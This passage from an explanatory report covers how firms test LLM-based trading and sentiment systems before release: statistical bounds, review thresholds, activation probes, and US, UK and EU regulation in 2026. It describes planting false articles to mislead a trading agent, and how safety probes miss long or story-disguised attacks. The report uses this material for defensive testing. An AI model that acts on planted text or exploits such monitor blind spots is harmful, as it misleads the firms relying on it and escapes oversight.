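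The test lasted about 32 trading days, so an annualized Sharpe ratio would have a standard error of about 2.8. Among the single models, GPT-4o-mini did best on Apple, Grok-4 on Alphabet and GPT-5-mini on Nvidia, the kind of pattern luck would produce. The researchers left trading costs for future work. The live test for Spain's securities regulator lasted ten months but ended in January 2026. Neither test included the models that a firm could choose in late 2026.

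A forward test of a few weeks is much better for finding faults than for proving a profit. If an agent makes a mistake, such as trading the wrong company, in 1% of its decisions, there is a 95% chance that the mistake will appear at least once in 300 decisions. An agent that makes one decision a day on each of 20 shares reaches 300 in 15 trading days. The logs from the first few weeks are more informative than the returns, provided that someone checks each decision against the documents the agent had read.

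## Deciding whether the system may go live

A trial with simulated trades takes weeks, so it belongs near the end of the release process. Faster checks can rule out many bad systems much earlier.

### Checks in order of cost

The firm should write down the pass mark for each check before running it, because it's tempting to relax the mark when a promising system narrowly misses it. Kong and colleagues want validity requirements to be strictly pass or fail. A backtest that used information from the future fails, however high its return.

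1. Describe the job on one page: what the system may read, decide and trade, and what counts as a correct answer. The release stops here if nobody can say whether a label refers to tone or price, because the later tests would then have no correct answers.
2. Run the tests that need almost no labelling, such as "loss narrows" against "loss widens", swapped company names, reordered options and repeated runs. Running 300 pairs five times takes 3,000 short model calls, which typically cost a few dollars. The release stops if the system fails more pairs than the firm allowed, or if label flips would cost more than the strategy can earn. In the earlier example with 50 companies, flips cost between 0.25% and 5.2% of the capital a year, so a strategy that expects to earn 4% could fail on this alone.
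3. Score the system on labelled headlines and graded figures. Three people who each spend 30 seconds on 1,000 headlines need 25 hours in total. The release stops if the signed bias score is outside the limit, or if more wrong figures survive recomputation and source checks than reviewers could handle.
4. Check the backtest. This needs dated documents, old prices and the list of companies as it stood at the time. The release stops if the profit exists only before the training cutoff, or disappears at prices the firm could really have traded at. Sury describes a student project that "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly until the test moved past the model's cutoff. A high Lookahead Propensity alone doesn't show that a strategy is worthless, but if forecasts work better where recall is stronger, the firm shouldn't count the earlier returns.
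5. Try to make the agent misbehave, using an invented article, two nearly identical shares and a false risk report. One order that gets past a hard limit stops the release, since ordinary code should make that impossible.
6. Train a probe, if the firm has the model's weights and many confidently wrong answers remain. This takes thousands of graded answers. The probe only decides which answers a person sees, so a bad result means leaving out the probe. It stops the release only if the firm was relying on it to make the remaining errors tolerable.
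7. Run the system on live news with simulated trades, then with small amounts of money. A trade in the wrong company stops the release, and so does any order that the logs can't explain.

The table gives the cheapest adequate test for each failure. "Text" means that the firm only has to send prompts and read answers.

| Failure | Cheapest adequate test | Access needed | Evidence that the test works |
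|---|---|---|---|
| Misread phrase | Pairs that differ in one word | Text | Two FinBERT versions misread a smaller loss that larger models read correctly |
| Lean towards good or bad news | Signed bias score | Text and correct labels | It separated o3-mini from GPT-4.1 at equal accuracy |
| Preference for a company | Swapped names | Text | Other studies found name effects, but nobody has tested this as a release check |
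| Unstable label | Repeated runs | Text | Wang and Wang's 50 runs exposed sentences that changed class |
| Wrong figure | Recomputation and a source check | Text and source documents | FinGround detected hallucinations with an F1 of 91.4% |
| Confidently wrong figure that passes those checks | Linear probe | Activations | AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on filings, but not tested on answers that had passed the other checks |
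| Memory of past prices | Date-only question, then dates after the cutoff | Text, ideally with probabilities | Recalled directions predicted returns without any headline |
| Profit that nobody could have earned | Backtest with costs and obtainable prices | Orders and prices | Forecasts of the move to the opening price were useless after the opening |
| Two positions that are one bet | Portfolio volatility, calculated in code | Intended weights | The formula is standard, and GPT-5.5 proposed 160% in Alphabet's two share classes |
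| Trust in false text | One planted article, then five copies | Text and logs | The studies of trading agents described earlier did not try it |
| Silent model update | Fixed texts every day | Text | The alarm threshold follows from the normal rate of flips |

Only the probe needs access to the model's activations. The last few tests are based more on arithmetic or common sense than on published trials, so a firm should first try them on a system in which it has deliberately planted a fault. If a test misses that fault, a clean result from it is weak evidence that a system is sound.

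### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a system handles 300 independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean test would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is the value of *p* for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and it is close to 3/n. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. With a single failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

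A failure rate of one per cent may still be too high. A system that reads 2,000 headlines a day could misread 20 of them daily and still be consistent with the test result. The bound is more reassuring when the system makes few decisions, or when another control would catch the failures.

News makes independence hard to achieve. If the 300 headlines cover 50 events with six headlines each, a model that misreads one headline about a takeover will probably misread the other five. In the worst case the firm has only 50 independent cases, and the bound is 5.8%. For partial dependence, a common approximation is

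effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of headlines per event and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same event. With six headlines per event and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 headlines count as about 86, which gives a bound of 3.4%. It's simpler to take one headline per event. Running one headline 300 times adds no cases at all, although it does measure instability.

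The bound also applies only to the kind of text the firm sampled, so a test on three hundred earnings headlines does not measure how the system handles news of a bankruptcy.

Repeated attempts further weaken the evidence that a pass provides. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, so if a firm makes ten changes that don't lower that rate and runs a fresh test after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Reusing the same 300 cases is worse, because the developers will have fixed the failures they saw. The final test needs cases that nobody has used before, and the firm should record how many attempts came before it.

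### When a person should check an answer

Suppose that a review costs $5, an uncaught error costs $200 and reviewers catch every error. Leaving an answer unchecked costs $200 × p on average, where p is the probability that it is wrong. Review is worthwhile when

p > 5 / 200 = 2.5%

If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they see, a review saves less, and the threshold rises to 5/160, or 3.1%. If they catch every error but a wrong figure would cost $2,000 because the position is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

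At these prices, the probe in Wang's experiment would be of little use. After reviewers had checked the 300 most suspicious of 1,000 answers, 18% of the rest would still be wrong. Each unchecked answer would cost $36 on average, so checking all of them at $5 each would be cheaper than checking none. A probe saves money only if it can identify a group of answers with an error rate below 2.5%, which can then go unchecked.

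The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 2.5% of the answers given a 2.5% chance of error are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the answers. Dividing every probability by three leaves the AUROC unchanged, but an answer with a 6% chance of error now appears to have a 2% chance and goes out unchecked. For 1,000 such answers, the firm saves $5,000 on reviews and loses $12,000 to errors.

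Miscalibration can easily come from the training data. To give a probe enough errors to learn from, a firm might train it on a set in which half the answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong in live use, the raw scores will be much too high. Provided that nothing else about the answers differs, the firm can correct the odds:

live odds = odds from the probe × (0.05/0.95) / (0.5/0.5)

A raw score of 33% corresponds to a real probability of about 2.5%. Without correcting for this, the firm would review far too many answers.

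To check calibration, the firm needs graded answers that were not used in training. It can group them by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual error rate. The group near the threshold has to be large. With 400 answers and a true error rate of 2.5%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 1% or 4%. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points takes about 3,900 answers. With fewer, a sensible firm will set the threshold lower and accept some unnecessary reviews.

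### A weaker model the firm can inspect, or a stronger one it can't

A firm can save the activations of a model it runs itself, but commercial interfaces generally don't return them. A vendor willing to help would still have to train a probe on the customer's own errors.

The choice depends on how many errors remain after review. In the earlier example, a probe-guided review of 200 of Qwen3-8B's 1,000 answers left 166 errors. With a closed model, the firm might have to pick the 200 answers at random, which would catch only about a fifth of the errors. Even so, fewer than 166 would remain if the closed model's original error rate were below about 21%, so a more accurate model can easily make up for a weaker detector. The firm could also apply recomputation and source checks to both models, in which case the probe would catch fewer additional errors.

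The ability to inspect the open model is a stronger reason to choose it when the two models perform about equally well, as Qwen 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did on the PhraseBank sentences that all annotators labeled the same way. A firm that only needs simple sentiment labels might also choose the open model because its weights change only when the firm changes them, and because the firm can fix the batch size and always see the output probabilities.

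Kong and colleagues recommend validating on open models because vendors of closed models often disclose little about their system prompts and updates. Using open models makes research easier to reproduce, but testing one doesn't validate the closed model that will place the trades.

TradeArena fed a closed model's answers into an open model and read the open model's activations. This doesn't show how the closed model reached its answers. If GPT-5.5 ignored the word "narrows", the open model's activations need not reflect that. The open model may still be a useful detector, since some errors can be spotted from the text alone. It is then working as a text classifier, so the firm should train it on the closed model's graded answers and compare it with cheaper text classifiers.

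### What changes in live use

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work to prepare probes for real traffic. These probes are built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so their error rates don't carry over to finance. The main difficulty, that live inputs differ from the ones a probe was trained on, probably does carry over.

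Most of the probes learned from short prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of harmless computer code:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
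| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails on long texts because the other tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a probe scores each of 20 harmful tokens at +5 and every other token at −1. With 20 other tokens, the average is +2 and the probe raises an alarm. With 10,000, the average is −0.99. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a long text has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. The probe in the third row, which the researchers selected for further tests, reduces both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

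Wang's probe averages over the tokens of the model's answer, so it may have the same weakness. If a firm trains it on answers of 200 tokens and later switches on a reasoning mode that writes 20,000, one wrong division becomes a tiny part of the average. The firm should test the probe on answers as long as those it expects in live use.

Kramár and colleagues also used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower measured error than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The error bars overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. In finance, the uncertain cases could go to a stronger model or a person.

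Deliberate deception remains a problem because a trading agent reads text from strangers who may profit from misleading it. A probe trained on honest mistakes cannot be relied on to detect their attempts, and the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### When to test again

CFA Institute advises firms to retest as models, tools and data change. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

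- A new model version calls for the whole sequence. The firm has to retrain any probe, because different weights produce different activations, and restart the clean backtest after the new cutoff.
- A new task needs new correct answers and a new probe, since Wang's probes transferred poorly even between two sets of questions about company reports.
- A new kind of document needs its own labelled sample before the system trades on it. A classifier tested on headlines may fail on full transcripts because of their length alone.
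- A new market regime doesn't change what "loss narrows" means, so the firm can skip most of the tests of wording. It does need to retest the strategy, because correlations, trading costs and the price reaction to good news may all have changed.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model, as the side effects of telling Gemma to be cautious showed. A firm can automate the quick text tests and the error table to run after every edit to the system prompt.

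The firm also needs a rule for stopping a live system. The rule might be to stop trading when the daily test set triggers an alarm, and to resume only after someone has found the cause. Keeping the trigger fixed matters more than its exact level, since people are slow to switch off a system that has recently made money.

### What regulators require in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on banks' models since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes testing on new data and later periods, validation before first use, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

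A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance probably still covers FinBERT when its sentiment labels feed a quantitative estimate, because FinBERT picks from fixed labels and doesn't generate text. It doesn't cover a GPT model doing the same job, even though the GPT model is harder to validate. The exclusion may not last. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

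The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is now the US government's term for AI. The framework sets out what bank examiners should consider, particularly for generative and agentic systems, and it covers market activities. Its central principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, not with technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

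Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that a single validation may not be enough when models, prompts or vendors change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may assess each use before deployment and after material changes. The OCC framework creates no new requirements, but it suggests which questions an examiner will ask. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, says that regulators have already asked banks how they limit, monitor, audit and shut down AI agents.

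The UK equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Financial Institutions News describes the principles as neutral about technology but written with AI models in mind, so they contain no exclusion like the American one. They also have more force than the American text. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". The firm also reports that the Financial Conduct Authority planned no new AI rules, but had indicated that guidance would follow at the end of 2026.

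The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats some financial uses as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. Trading is not on that list. The rules that matter most for a trading agent are therefore the older ones on automated orders:

- In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.
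- In the EU, the MiFID II rules that took effect in 2018 require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, limit the price and size of orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.
- The UK carried the EU's rules into its own law when it left.

The European rules apply when a computer sets the details of an order with little or no human involvement. They would normally cover an agent that places its own trades, but may not cover a model that only labels headlines for a portfolio manager. The bank guidance does not cover hedge funds, but Sury reports that US market regulators have signalled that existing duties to supervise and keep records also apply to AI. The requirements differ by type of firm and change over time, so compliance staff should check the current text before a release.

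No financial regulator appears to require a firm to inspect a model's activations. The Federal Reserve mentions interpretability measures only as one option for judging a model's design, alongside comparison with other models, and only for the systems its guidance covers. The OCC's framework includes explainability among seven factors for rating risk. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), this factor concerns whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal obligations. A log of the documents, calculations and limits behind each order is better evidence of that rationale than an explanation written by the model, because the experiments described earlier found that such explanations often don't match what drove the answer. A firm can keep such a log for any model.
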